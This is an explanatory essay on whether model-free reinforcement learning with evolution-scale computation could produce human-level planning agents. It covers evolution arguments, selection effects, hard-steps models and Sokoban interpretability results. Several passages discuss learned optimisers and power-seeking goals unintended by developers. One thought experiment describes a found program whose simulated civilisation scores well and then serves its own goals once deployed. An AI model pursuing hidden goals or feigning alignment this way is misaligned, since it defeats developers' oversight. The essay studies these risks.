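# Whether model-free reinforcement learning could produce human-level goal-directed agents, given as much computation as evolution used

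## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for how things went, and changes to make high scores more likely. Model-based RL algorithms use an explicit model of the environment to predict what each action will lead to. Model-free algorithms adjust behaviour directly from the scores, without such a model.

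Some researchers argue from evolution that model-free reinforcement learning (RL) could in principle produce agents as capable as humans. Evolution had no model of the world and no plan. It varied organisms blindly and kept the variants that left more offspring, and it eventually produced humans, who do model the world and plan. The claim is that model-free RL could do the same if it had a comparable amount of computation (a common estimate for evolution is about 10^41 arithmetic operations) and an environment full of other learning agents, whose improvement keeps raising the difficulty. "Goal-directed" means that the resulting agents would choose actions for their consequences. "Human-level" means that they could pursue goals across as wide a range of new situations as a person can, so a program that beats every human at Go but can do nothing else doesn't qualify.

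### Reward, return, policy and value

An RL problem has few ingredients. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, list four: states (the situations an agent can be in), the actions available in each state, the transitions from state to state that actions bring about, and utilities, the immediate worth of each state. Machine learning usually calls that last quantity the reward, a number $r_t$ that arrives at each time step $t$. An agent that looked only to the next reward would be short-sighted, so RL algorithms aim at the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

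$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that uses what the agent has observed to assign a probability to each action $a$ in situation $s$. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, written $\theta$. The *value* of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there on, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$.

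Policy-gradient algorithms change the policy itself. Once the agent has taken action $a_t$ and collected the return $G_t$, the simplest version makes this update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The term with $\nabla$ is the direction in which to shift the weights to make the action more probable, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The update makes the action just taken more likely, in proportion to how well things went afterwards, but uses no information about why they went that way. Suppose an agent has two levers, one adjustable preference for each, and no initial leaning, so it presses each half the time. It presses lever A and gets a return of 10. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the usual exponential formula for turning preferences into probabilities, that single update raises the probability of A from 50% to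 about 73%.

Q-learning works on the values instead, and lets the agent pick whichever action has the highest one. When action $a$ in state $s$ brings reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, the update is:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

The bracket is the difference between a new estimate and the agent's old one. The new estimate is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action now available. The algorithm moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new one. It uses the state that actually followed the action, without ever predicting which state would follow.

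### Two levers and some spoiled food

The difference between model-free and model-based agents is easiest to see when something changes. Suppose a box has two levers, where A delivers food worth 10 and B delivers water worth 6. Each press ends a round, so there are no later rewards to add. After long training, a Q-learner, which is model-free, stores two numbers, 10 for A and 6 for B. A model-based agent with the same experience stores what each lever delivers and how much food and water are worth, then works out each lever's value when it has to choose. As long as nothing changes, both agents press A.

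Now an experimenter takes each agent out of the box, feeds it the same food there, and makes it ill. Food is now worth 0, and neither agent has touched a lever since. When the model-based agent returns, it works out that A leads to food, worth 0, and B leads to water, worth 6, so it presses B at the first opportunity. The Q-learner has nothing that connects the illness with the lever, so its estimate for A falls only when it presses A and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.2, each such press lowers the estimate by a fifth of its current value.

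| Situation | Value of A | Value of B | Next press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, end of training | 10 | 6 | A |
| Model-based agent, after the illness | 0 | 6 | B |
| Q-learner, after the illness | 10 | 6 | A |
| Q-learner, after one more press of A | 8 | 6 | A |
| Q-learner, after two | 6.4 | 6 | A |
| Q-learner, after three | 5.12 | 6 | B |

This is a numerical version of the outcome-devaluation test from animal psychology. In the laboratory, experimenters deliver no rewards during the final stage, so the animal can't learn the food's new value by pressing the lever. The rat experiments in *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* used almost the same set-up. One lever delivered food pellets and the other sucrose solution. The rats had free access to one of the two rewards for an hour, then had ten minutes with both levers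 and no deliveries. The score was the number of presses on the still-valued lever minus presses on the devalued one, divided by the total. An animal that presses only the still-valued lever scores 1, and one that ignores the devaluation scores around 0.

Animals behave in both ways. After moderate training they respond to the devaluation, and after extensive training they stop responding to it. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes this pattern as a repeated finding in both animals and humans. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less when they had just had their fill of the flavour it delivered. Many psychologists now use model-free RL to explain habit and model-based RL to explain goal-directed action. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that looking up a stored value takes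 very little computation but leaves the agent stuck when the world changes, while computing values from a model takes a lot of computation but lets the agent adapt quickly.

### The algorithm and the policy it produces

"Model-free" describes the algorithm that does the training, while "consequentialist" describes the policy it produces. A consequentialist agent selects actions because of the outcomes it predicts from them (the word carries no ethical doctrine here). So even if model-free learning is habit, and habit takes no account of consequences, that doesn't rule out training a human-level agent this way. The Q-learner above stored only two numbers, which left no room for a consequentialist policy, but a neural network with a memory has plenty of room for one.

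Suppose the training uses thousands of boxes. In each box, one lever, chosen at random, gives food and the other gives water, and the agent gets to try both. It then leaves the box, tastes the food, which has spoiled in half the cases, and returns for one press that counts. A policy that ignores the taste can average at most 6, by always choosing water; always choosing food averages 5. A policy that combines which lever gives food with whether the food is still good averages 8. The policy-gradient update has no access to this reasoning, but it strengthens the weights that support it because they lead to more reward. If the training works, the network will pass the devaluation test in a box it has never seen before, on its first press after tasting the food, even though the training algorithm was model-free throughout.

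Passing wouldn't prove that the network plans, though, because in a world this small it could pass with four memorised rules, one for each combination of where the food is (A or B) and whether it is spoiled. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter criterion. Under this criterion, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions (plans), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Earlier definitions required an explicit world model, which rules out model-free agents from the start. The paper requires only that the agent make the predictions somehow, and it reports that a model-free agent meets the criterion in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

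The two families therefore differ in whether the designers built in the model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that in model-based RL, the designers decide where the model sits and how the system learns it. MuZero, a well-known game-playing system, is model-based. It runs a search procedure over a model that its designers gave it the machinery to learn. After model-free training, researchers have to examine the network to find out whether it contains a model.

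Some papers use these terms differently. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents model-free methods as almost the opposite of planning. Patsantzis (2025), in *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning*, writes that a model-free agent "cannot plan", and then uses a planner to train a model-free controller that solves every grid-navigation problem the planner solves. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) refer to "implicit planning by model-free agents" in the subtitle of *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. Much of this disagreement is over the definition of planning. If planning requires an explicit model by definition, the question becomes whether a model-free agent can do whatever a planner can do, and the claim about evolution can be restated in those terms.

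The comparison with humans needs a strict sense of "consequentialist", in which the agent can predict the results of actions for which it has no record of reward, as people did when they planned the first Moon landing. The word can also be used more loosely. A Q-value is an estimate of what will follow an action, so one could call even the two-number Q-learner a consequentialist, but that would make the claim nearly trivial.

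Evolution is the standard example of the difference between an algorithm and its product. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats it as the outermost of several nested levels of optimisation. Natural selection is a slow *outer loop* that shapes brains, and the brains run a much faster *inner loop* of learning and planning within a lifetime. An outer loop without foresight can therefore produce an inner loop that plans ahead.

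### Three readings of "in principle"

People who say that model-free RL could "in principle" produce human-level agents may mean different things. The weakest claim is that some network of reasonable size, with the right weights, would act as a human-level consequentialist. The human brain is decent evidence for this for anyone who thinks an artificial network can reproduce what neurons compute, but it doesn't show how to find those weights.

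A more demanding reading is that training would find them. Policy-gradient training moves in small steps, and each step depends on the returns that the current policy happens to collect. In the thousands of boxes, remembering the taste of the food earns nothing until the network also remembers which lever gives food. In a toy problem, the network will soon acquire both abilities by chance. But if a skill needs a thousand such parts, each useless without the others, chance may not produce them all within any feasible amount of computation. Evolution is relevant to this reading because it was a blind search that produced human minds, though it searched differently from gradient training.

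The environment must also be one in which consequentialists earn more reward than agents that act from habit, because training pushes towards whatever earns the most. In the first box, food never spoiled during training, so an agent that stored two numbers earned as much as a planner would have, and another 10^41 operations would have made no difference. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) deals with a version of this problem. It uses a "thought MDP", a Markov decision process (the mathematical form of an RL problem) that includes steps of thought that act on the agent's internal state. Thinking emerges there when changing the internal state leads to a better choice of action afterwards. The other learning agents in the claim matter here because opponents who adapt will eventually make a fixed habit stop working.

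Evidence for one reading doesn't carry over to the rest. A researcher who sets a network's weights by hand so that it plans has shown only that such a network exists. A proof that the best policy in some environment must plan leaves open whether training gets anywhere near that policy. Failures are hard to interpret, because a training run that produces only habits may mean that the search got stuck or that the environment didn't require anything more. A run that produces a planner is much better evidence, since it more or less settles all three questions, but only for that task. Sokoban on an eight-by-eight board, for example, is much narrower than the range of tasks humans can handle.

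### What hangs on it

Proponents value the claim chiefly as an upper bound on how hard it is to build human-level AI. If a search this crude is enough, then building human-level AI is at most as hard as running the search, and it requires no undiscovered theory of intelligence. Better methods could only reduce the computation needed. This bound holds only if training would find a human-level network and someone can supply an environment that rewards it, so it isn't enough to claim that such a network exists. The bound may also be too high to be useful. Some doubters grant that purely model-free training might work in a sufficiently rich simulation, but answer that it would take an astronomical amount of computation.

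In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Steven Byrnes (2021) makes a different objection. He compares the human genome to the code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. In this comparison, engineers do evolution's job, so the amount of computation that evolution needed is weak evidence of how much they will need. The objection does not refute the claim, because model-free RL might be able to do what evolution did even if people develop AI another way long before anyone tries it.

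The claim also matters for safety. If training on reward alone can produce planning, developers could end up with systems that pursue goals although nobody designed a planner or chose the goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that neural networks could learn to plan towards goals they represent internally, and that those goals could differ from what the developers intended, which could lead to unwanted power-seeking.

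Byrnes is more pessimistic still. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a February 2026 post, he describes consequentialism as having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. He thinks RL agents and planning algorithms produce this by default, along with ruthlessness, unless someone works out how to prevent it. But the "brain-like" system he has in mind is model-based from the start, so his pessimism doesn't depend on model-free training ever producing a planner. He can hold this view and still reject the comparison with evolution.

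## Evolution as evidence that blind search can find intelligence, up to 2017

The argument from evolution is older than modern reinforcement learning. The roboticist Hans Moravec made it in 1976 by comparing intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Philosophers later set the argument out as premises, which makes it easier to see where it might fail.

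### The argument in premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. A nuclear war or a decision to stop the research would count as preventing it. Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution works without intelligence or forethought. People have both, so in principle they should produce human-level intelligence much faster.

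Someone who thinks that evolution had supernatural help or enormous luck can resist this argument. Chalmers therefore suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise more plausible, and the doubters then have to deny the first. He still finds the first plausible, but he doesn't estimate how lucky evolution was.

That is the question that Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, take up. They separate two arguments that are easy to run together. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers copy evolution's method:

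1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to run genetic algorithms with as much cumulative optimisation power as natural selection had.
4. So before long, genetic algorithms will produce systems with human-level intelligence.

A genetic algorithm is a program that randomly varies a population of candidate solutions, keeps the best ones and repeats. The argument from problem difficulty shares its first two premises with the argument from genetic algorithms but leaves the method open. Its third premise is that a problem that wasn't hard for evolution can't be extremely difficult for engineers. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, accepting this premise requires some optimism about engineers, which evidence from evolution can't justify. Someone optimistic enough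 wouldn't need the argument from evolution, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

By Shulman and Bostrom's estimates, even another century of Moore's law (the steady growth in computing power per dollar) wouldn't be enough to simulate all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore depends on how much computation a better-directed search could save. It could probably save a lot, because much of natural selection was for things other than intelligence, such as defenses against parasites. Bigger brains also use more energy and slow down maturation, and learning is less useful to animals that die young. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Engineers could avoid much of this waste and could set intelligence tests that get gradually harder. But Shulman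 and Bostrom found no good way to estimate the savings, which for all they knew could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The claim about model-free RL resembles the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It assumes that the computation is available, so doubts about Moore's law don't affect it. It still depends on premise 2 and on the further assumption that RL searches at least as well as natural selection did with the same resources.

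### Only the successful planets have anyone to ask

Premise 2 is less certain than it looks. Evolution produced humans, but it might have failed to produce intelligent life on a vast number of other planets, where nobody would exist to notice. Every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, however rare success is. This bias in the evidence is called an observation selection effect.

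Suppose a universe contains 10^15 planets with life. On the Easy hypothesis, intelligence evolves on 1 in 10 of them, so there are 10^14 civilisations. On the Rare hypothesis, it evolves on 1 in 10^12, so there are about 1,000. If someone outside the universe picked one of these planets at random and found intelligent life there, that would favour Easy over Rare by a factor of 10^11. Humans didn't pick Earth at random, though, and philosophers disagree about what humans should conclude from their own existence.

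One approach is the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), under which people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as "evolved intelligent beings". Another approach adds the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), under which a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference between the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of these people learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, she should assign heads a probability of 100/101, because everyone is in such a room after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. Under SIA, she should start out thinking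 tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning her room number then brings her back to even odds.

The same rules give very different answers about planets. Under SSA with the reference class of evolved intelligent beings, every member lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, whichever hypothesis is true, so the fact that humans evolved doesn't favour either one. SIA weights each hypothesis by its number of observers. If civilisations are about equally populous, Easy gains a factor of 10^14/10^3 = 10^11, the same as for a planet picked at random.

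| Way of reasoning | Starting from even odds | Starting from a billion to one for Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Earth as a randomly picked planet | 10^11 to 1 for Easy | 100 to 1 for Easy |
| SSA | Even odds | A billion to one for Rare |
| SIA | 10^11 to 1 for Easy | 100 to 1 for Easy |

The SSA result depends on the universe being large. If there were only a million planets with life, Rare would give one chance in a million that anyone evolved anywhere, so the existence of even one civilisation would be strong evidence against Rare. In a universe with 10^15 such planets, somebody evolves on either hypothesis, so the existence of a civilisation is no longer evidence against Rare.

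Premise 2 is almost certain for someone who accepts SIA, though there are two complications. First, if intelligence evolved quickly nearly everywhere, few civilisations would appear as late in a planet's history as humans did, so SIA favours a middling difficulty over a very low one. Second, if advanced civilisations can run huge numbers of simulated observers, a few civilisations per galaxy might produce nearly as many observers as a civilisation around every star. SIA would then barely favour the easier hypothesis, and Rare might do much better than it does in the table. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA still rules out extreme difficulty, but allows the evolution of intelligence to be some orders of magnitude harder than one success per solar system.

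SIA is troubling because it can outweigh extremely strong evidence. Shulman and Bostrom compare a hypothesis on which intelligence evolves easily with one on which it evolves on only 1 planet in 10^1000. Even if biological evidence favoured the second by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the first. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like them should be certain that they live in one. Those who find these implications unacceptable have to support premise 2 with details of the fossil record that the selection effect doesn't guarantee.

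### Crows, octopuses and elephants

A civilisation is bound to find that each step needed for its existence happened at least once among its ancestors, but not that any step happened twice. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore evidence about how easily that ability evolves, even for observers who accept the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

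Complex learning, memory and tool use have evolved several times on Earth, starting from very simple nervous systems. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have large central nervous systems, remember, communicate visually and use tools. The common ancestor of humans and crows lived about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from the human line about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem to have some sense of number. Shulman and Bostrom take this repeated evolution as evidence against any hypothesis that it takes extraordinary luck to get from the earliest nervous systems to a crow's brain.

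This evidence is limited because all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor. On Shulman and Bostrom's account, nervous systems evolved only once, and that event might have been extraordinarily unlikely. The ancestor may also have had some less visible trait that made intelligence easier to evolve. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

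No second lineage has reached the human level, so convergence can't show that the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence was easy. But the lack of a second lineage is weaker evidence that the step was hard than it seems. Humans spread everywhere, became the dominant tool-users and caused mass extinctions, including those of the other hominids. If the first intelligent species usually does this, most civilisations will find themselves alone on their planets even where a second success would have been easy.

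Crow brains may also be the wrong kind of evidence. Chess programs beat every human at chess, yet nobody can turn one into a general intelligence by improving it. If the crow's brain couldn't be improved into a general intelligence either, then how easily it evolved tells us little about how easily human intelligence could evolve.

Some older fossil data suggest that brain size relative to body size stagnated throughout the age of the dinosaurs and started rising only after the mass extinction that ended it. If so, crows, elephants and humans would all owe their chance to evolve intelligence to the same extinction, and they wouldn't be fully independent cases of evolution finding intelligence. The octopus may be an exception, since the extinction need not have changed the oceans in the same way, but its history is hard to check because soft bodies rarely fossilise.

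### A limit on the number of hard steps

The second kind of evidence is timing, starting with the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 argument that intelligence is hard to evolve. Evolution took roughly 4 billion years to produce humans, and Earth will stay habitable for about 5.5 billion in total. Carter argued that this near-match is suspicious. The time evolution typically needs has no obvious connection with the lifetime of the Sun, so it's probably either much shorter or much longer than the habitable period. If it were much shorter, Earth's first civilisation would be unlikely to appear so late. So it's probably much longer, in which case most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

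The same reasoning limits how many improbable steps there were. Call a step *hard* if its average waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compares such steps to locks. A person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the average times needed are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the two easy locks take about their average times, but the last three all take roughly the same time, around 0.2 or 0.3 hours, because otherwise the person would have run out of time. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would take about that long in the successful runs.

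A short calculation shows why. Suppose intelligence needs $n$ hard steps in sequence, and step $i$ has average waiting time $\tau_i$. The chance of finishing them all by time $t$ is approximately

$$P(t) \approx \frac{t^n}{n!\,\tau_1 \tau_2 \cdots \tau_n}$$

If $T$ is the whole habitable period, then among planets that succeed at all, the fraction that have succeeded by time $t$ is

$$\frac{P(t)}{P(T)} = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

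Because the waiting times cancel, the history of a successful planet gives almost no information about how hard its hard steps were, but it does give information about how many there were. Earth has 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion, so $t/T$ is 0.8, and the chance that a successful planet with n hard steps would finish as early as Earth is 0.8^n. For seven steps this is about 0.21, which matches Hanson's finding of 21%. For 20 steps it is about 1%, and for 100 steps about 2 in 10 billion. Earth's timing therefore all but rules out hypotheses with hundreds of hard steps, because they predict that successful planets finish just before the end.

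The hard steps should also be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history, so few are likely to fall in any short period. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened in the 6 million years since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps, for example, and the last was completed when humans appeared, the chance that any of the other six also fell in those 6 million years is under 1%.

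This model can't detect one kind of bad luck. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on almost every planet, but most early designs can't develop into anything like a human brain, and whichever design comes first keeps better ones from getting started. Most planets would then never produce human-level intelligence, while the lucky ones would show a perfectly normal history. The model also assumes that catastrophes never undo a completed step, although Shulman and Bostrom think plausible rates of catastrophe would make only a modest difference.

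Convergent evolution and timing together narrow down where evolution could have needed extraordinary luck. It could have been in the origin of life or of complex cells, in the first nervous systems, or in one step on the way from apes to humans. It probably wasn't between worms and crows, and it wasn't spread over hundreds of small improvements to the brain. Luck in the origin of life or of complex cells matters little for AI, because engineers don't have to reinvent cells. If the lucky step was the neuron, artificial neural networks may already supply it, provided they copy the feature that mattered. A lucky step between apes and humans would count much more against the claim that RL could produce human-level agents, because training would still have to find it.

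Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports premise 2 and that SSA supports it moderately at best. That seems fair, although "moderately" could cover a wide range of probabilities. The timing evidence limits how many hard steps there could have been but barely constrains how hard each one was, and a single sufficiently improbable step would make premise 2 false.

### If success is rare, how much computation would it take?

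The selection effect also casts doubt on using evolution as an upper bound on the computation needed. If only 1 planet in 10^12 succeeds, a single repeat of Earth's history, usually estimated at 10^41 operations, would almost certainly fail. Restarting from scratch until one run succeeded would take about 10^12 attempts, or 10^53 operations. Nobody knows the success rate, and it could be far lower in an infinite universe, so the estimate no longer seems to give an upper bound.

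One answer is that starting again from scratch is a terrible way to use the extra computation. Each failed planet may have completed several of the hard steps, and a restart throws them away. It would be better to let one run continue, since a simulated planet doesn't have to stop when its sun gets too hot. By the formula above, the chance of success grows as $t^n$. To raise it from a small probability $p$ to something near even odds, the run has to be longer by a factor of roughly

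$$p^{-1/n}$$

With $p = 10^{-12}$ and one hard step, the factor is 10^12, so continuing is no better than restarting. With three hard steps it's 10,000, and with six it's only 100, which brings the total to 10^43 operations. Curiously, for a given success rate, many hard steps weaken the bound less than a single one does.

In Hanson's later model of civilisations that expand across space, the great distances between them suggest roughly one origin per 10^20 planets, and he puts the number of hard steps at around ten. The correction is then 10^(20/10), or a factor of 100, which is small for an estimate already uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

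This answer depends heavily on the model. It needs a value for $p$, and the approximation becomes less accurate as the chance of success grows. It also assumes that waiting longer always helps, which isn't true for a planet where nervous systems evolved early into a form that can't lead to intelligence. So it greatly weakens the objection but doesn't restore a firm upper bound.

A different reply relies on the timing evidence. If the abilities that matter most for general intelligence appeared in the last few million years, they probably evolved too quickly to require many hard steps, and the selection effect would mostly apply to earlier steps that AI developers can skip. That premise might be wrong, because the crucial lucky step might have been in the design of much older nervous systems.

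Some critics would rather drop the evolutionary figure. They think a forecast should start from whatever simple model best fits the history of AI, and that evolution's total computation fits it poorly because it wouldn't have led anyone to expect the success of deep learning. This is a reasonable objection to using the figure as a prediction, but a weaker one to using it only as an upper bound.

### From feasible AI to trained agents

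Chalmers, like Shulman and Bostrom, asked whether people could build human-level AI at all. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, became interested in what an intelligent agent would be trying to do if a blind search found one.

By 2017 this was part of a long disagreement between Paul Christiano, whom Shulman and Bostrom thank for comments, and several researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They disagreed about whether to work on aligning "messy" AI, the kind produced by gradient descent (the gradual adjustment of a network's weights) or brute-force search. The MIRI researchers wanted to understand the principles of intelligence well enough to design an agent whose reasons for acting they could follow, because they found it hard to see how anyone could trust an agent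 built without that understanding. Christiano wanted to start with whatever methods worked best and look for an aligned version of each that needed only modestly more resources. He suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, and that learning might be the most effective way to acquire it.

Both sides thought that highly intelligent agents could have almost any goal, and that agents found by brute-force search would by default have values very different from human ones. They also broadly accepted that such a search could find capable agents. The argument from evolution was no longer the focus, and they disagreed about what to do if its conclusion was true.

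In an extreme example from the time, the search finds a program that itself runs evolution. Developers collect a set of tasks so broad that only a general intelligence could do well on all of them, then search for a short program that takes in data from the internet and returns a high-scoring policy. One such program simulates a universe with simple random physics and a computer terminal somewhere in it. The program reruns the simulation until somebody in it uses the terminal, then gives them the internet data and returns their answer as the policy.

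In enough runs, life evolves, some of it becomes intelligent, and a civilisation finds the terminal. Its members might work out what the terminal is for and supply a policy that does well on the tasks, then serves their own goals once it's in use. The search selected only for good scores, but it found agents who get good scores for reasons unrelated to what the developers wanted. Similarly, one can think of Earth as a single agent that reached the Moon, though it got there only through humans, who had their own plans.

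This example is weak evidence about RL. It shows that if a universe with simple physics can produce capable agents, then some short program leads to them, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to find and run that program. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps rather than trying short programs one by one, and nothing in the example suggests that small steps would lead to a simulated universe.

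By 2023 some alignment researchers were giving a more ordinary reason to expect consequentialists, that choosing actions for their outcomes is useful. Fixing a sink more or less requires it, since success means the sink works afterwards, though multiplying large numbers does not. Even a system that only proves theorems would benefit from thinking ahead about which lines of thought are likely to be fruitful. On this view, longer tasks reward longer-term consequentialism, at least once a system is capable enough to benefit. This addresses one condition for the claim about RL, that the environment must reward agents who plan, but leaves open whether training would find them.

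One can accept all of this and still doubt that the training methods of the time would produce powerful agents with long-term goals. Language models learned mainly by predicting the next word, and RL agents mostly learned fairly short tasks in worlds that were easy to simulate. When training scores each prediction separately, gradient descent works against predicting one word badly to make later words easier to predict. A very capable network might still develop long-term goals, perhaps because they come with some simple, general way of solving problems, but that is speculation. This doubt applies to short tasks and simple worlds, so it doesn't count against the claim that RL could succeed with evolution's computation and a much richer environment.

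It isn't clear who first combined model-free RL, as much computation as evolution used, and a world full of other learning agents into a single claim. Chalmers lists artificial evolution and machine learning as separate routes to AI. Shulman and Bostrom consider computation on evolution's scale, but they discuss genetic algorithms, and the 2017 disagreement over messy AI didn't depend on any amount of computation or on populations of agents. The other agents are the most interesting addition. Shulman and Bostrom cite evolutionary arms races as an example of selection wasted on traits unrelated to intelligence. Researchers who train many agents together are counting on a different kind of arms race, in which the agents have to outthink each other.

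## Whether model-free training can produce a planner, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016, researchers have trained neural networks with model-free RL and then checked whether the networks had acquired learning or planning procedures that nobody programmed. The most detailed evidence comes from the puzzle game Sokoban, where two teams found plans inside trained networks and changed the networks' behaviour by editing those plans. Since 2025, researchers have also proved theorems about what a sufficiently capable agent must contain, however it was trained.

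### Learning that doesn't change the weights

A policy-gradient update changes the weights only slightly, so ordinary RL needs a lot of experience to change what an agent does. A recurrent network can adapt faster because it carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from one time step to the next, so recent events can alter its behaviour while the weights stay fixed. In 2016, Duan et al. and Wang et al. independently showed that model-free training can teach a recurrent network to use its hidden state to learn quickly.

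Suppose a slot machine has two arms. One pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It gets 100 pulls and then moves to another machine, where the good arm may be on the other side. At each step the network receives its last action and the last payout as inputs. Training might go like this:

1. At first the network makes no use of these inputs and wins half the time.
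2. By chance, its weights make it slightly more likely to repeat an arm that has just paid out. Those repeats earn more on average, so the updates strengthen the tendency.
3. Eventually it always repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss. From the second pull on, this puts it on the good arm 90% of the time, and it wins 82% of its pulls.
4. This rule still abandons the good arm after one unlucky pull. Weights that keep a running tally in the hidden state avoid the mistake and win close to 90%, so further training favours them.

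Researchers can then freeze the weights and give the network a machine it has never seen. The network still finds the good arm within a few pulls, because it now learns by updating its hidden state. Training is the outer loop, which has produced an inner loop that learns much faster.

Keeping a tally isn't planning, so Wang's group also used a two-stage task from psychology. The agent first chooses A or B. Each choice usually leads to its own second-stage state but occasionally leads to the other one, and the chance of a reward depends on the state reached. Suppose the agent chooses A, lands in the state that usually follows B, and gets a reward there. A simple habit learner repeats A because A came before the reward. An agent that takes the transitions into account chooses B, which is more likely to lead back to that state. The trained network behaved like the second agent, although its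 training algorithm was model-free.

As in the spoiled food example, though, a network could get the same result from a few memorised rules, such as "after a reward that followed an unusual transition, switch". To find out whether a network plans, researchers need to test it on tasks with too many situations for such rules, and preferably also examine its internal workings.

### What favours search over a store of habits

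*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is about when training would produce a system that does its own optimising rather than one that relies on a large store of heuristics that worked during training. They called the first kind a mesa-optimiser and were concerned that it might pursue goals its developers hadn't intended.

They expected varied tasks to favour search. Training can do only so much optimisation, and if it must tune separate heuristics for a thousand kinds of situation, each gets little of it. A single search procedure improves performance in all of them. They also expected search to do better when training favours simple solutions, since a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. But the network needs enough memory and computing steps to run a search when it acts, and a penalty on running time favours stored answers.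 Training must also be able to reach the search procedure through small improvements.

These reasons to expect search don't guarantee it. It's hard to say in advance how varied the tasks need to be, or whether the small improvements exist. Sokoban is a good place to look because a generator can supply hundreds of thousands of different levels, and careless moves often make a level unsolvable.

### Sokoban, judged by behaviour

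In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used a standard model-free algorithm to train a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) on levels with four boxes and a ten-by-ten board whose outer squares are walls.

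A DRC's hidden state has the same layout as the board. Each square has its own group of numbers, which the network updates from that square and its neighbours. The best all-round version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times for every move in the game. These repeats, called ticks, let it compute for longer before acting. The design specifies no model of the game and no search procedure.

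Some of the competing networks did have a planning structure built in. I2A simulates possible futures, ATreeC has the form of a search tree, and VIN copies a classical planning method called value iteration. After a billion steps of training, the DRC beat all of them on levels it had never seen:

| Network | Planning structure built in? | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
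|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | No | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep image network) | No | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | No | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Yes | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without the board layout | No | 5% | 74% |
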